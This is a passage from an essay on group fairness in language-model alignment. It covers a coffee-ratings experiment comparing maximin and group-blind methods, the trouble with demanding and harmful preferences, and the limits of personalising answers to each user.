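Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served of six groups was 1.08, compared with 1.25 when the same algorithm ignored groups, 1.28 with an existing method that also ignored them, and 1.12 when people got coffees at random. The methods that ignored groups raised average utility but made several groups worse off than random choice did. The simulated choices always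 followed the ratings, a limiting case in which the bound guarantees nothing, so the good results depend on the data as well as the algorithm.

A group can have low distortion and still be badly off. A group that gets 0.29 against a benchmark of 0.30 has a distortion of 1.03, while a group that gets 0.60 against a benchmark of 0.90 has a distortion of 1.5. Maximin gives priority to the first group, while a rule that minimises the highest distortion gives priority to the second.

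### Demanding and harmful preferences

None of these studies addresses whether a group's low reward entitles it to better service. Suppose one group is satisfied only by expert answers with full references. Model 1 gives this group a utility of 0.40 and everyone else 0.80, while under Model 2 the utilities are 0.42 and 0.55, respectively. Maximin selects Model 2, so the most demanding group largely determines what everyone gets. Groups would also have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

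If these are the only two models, comparing each group with its own best result selects Model 1. It gives the demanding group 95% of its best, while Model 2 would give everyone else only 69% of theirs. But the same figures could describe speakers of a language in which both models write badly. Using this comparison, like using minimax regret, would then mean accepting the neglect of their language, so the developer has to find out why a group's rewards are low.

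Rawls measured advantage by primary goods, so expensive tastes alone would not make someone one of the least advantaged. A developer can similarly measure whether people understand the answers and can complete their tasks, instead of how much they like them. This supports prioritizing the neglected speakers but not the people who insist on full references.

Harmful preferences are a more serious problem. If a group wants help with fraud or insults aimed at another group, a model that refuses will get low rewards from that group, so maximin will give the group priority. The penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't reliably keep harmful answers rare. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that the reference model gives 0.1% of the time rises to about 9% if its reward is 2.3 points higher than the alternatives'.

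It is better to rule out harmful answers before comparing groups, much as Rawls's basic liberties limit what the difference principle can justify. But someone still has to decide what counts as harmful, and a developer who excludes every opinion that most people dislike will silence the minorities that max-min training should protect. The reason for excluding an answer, such as the injury it would cause to others, should therefore not depend on how many people share a preference.

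### Different answers for different groups

Personalisation can remove the conflict between groups. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user who prefer different answers. Each user gets a utility of 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other. No fixed mix of answers can give the population an average utility above 0.5, but a model that recognises each user's type can give everyone 1.

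Tailoring responses to each user is the best solution for differences in length, tone or technical detail, but the model needs information about each user. It may have none for a new user, and collecting it can threaten people's privacy. Group membership is a rough guide to what an individual wants. A model that gives all older users simple explanations will annoy a retired engineer, so asking people what they want is often better than guessing from their age.

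Some answers can't vary from person to person. A shared forum needs one moderation policy, and an assistant that divides its help among several people, as in the veil-of-ignorance experiments by Weidinger and colleagues, can't give all of it to each of them. In such cases the developer still has to choose between the groups' interests. Personalisation also makes harmful preferences easier to satisfy, because a model can give one user what it would never give everyone, so the same limits on harmful answers have to apply to every user.
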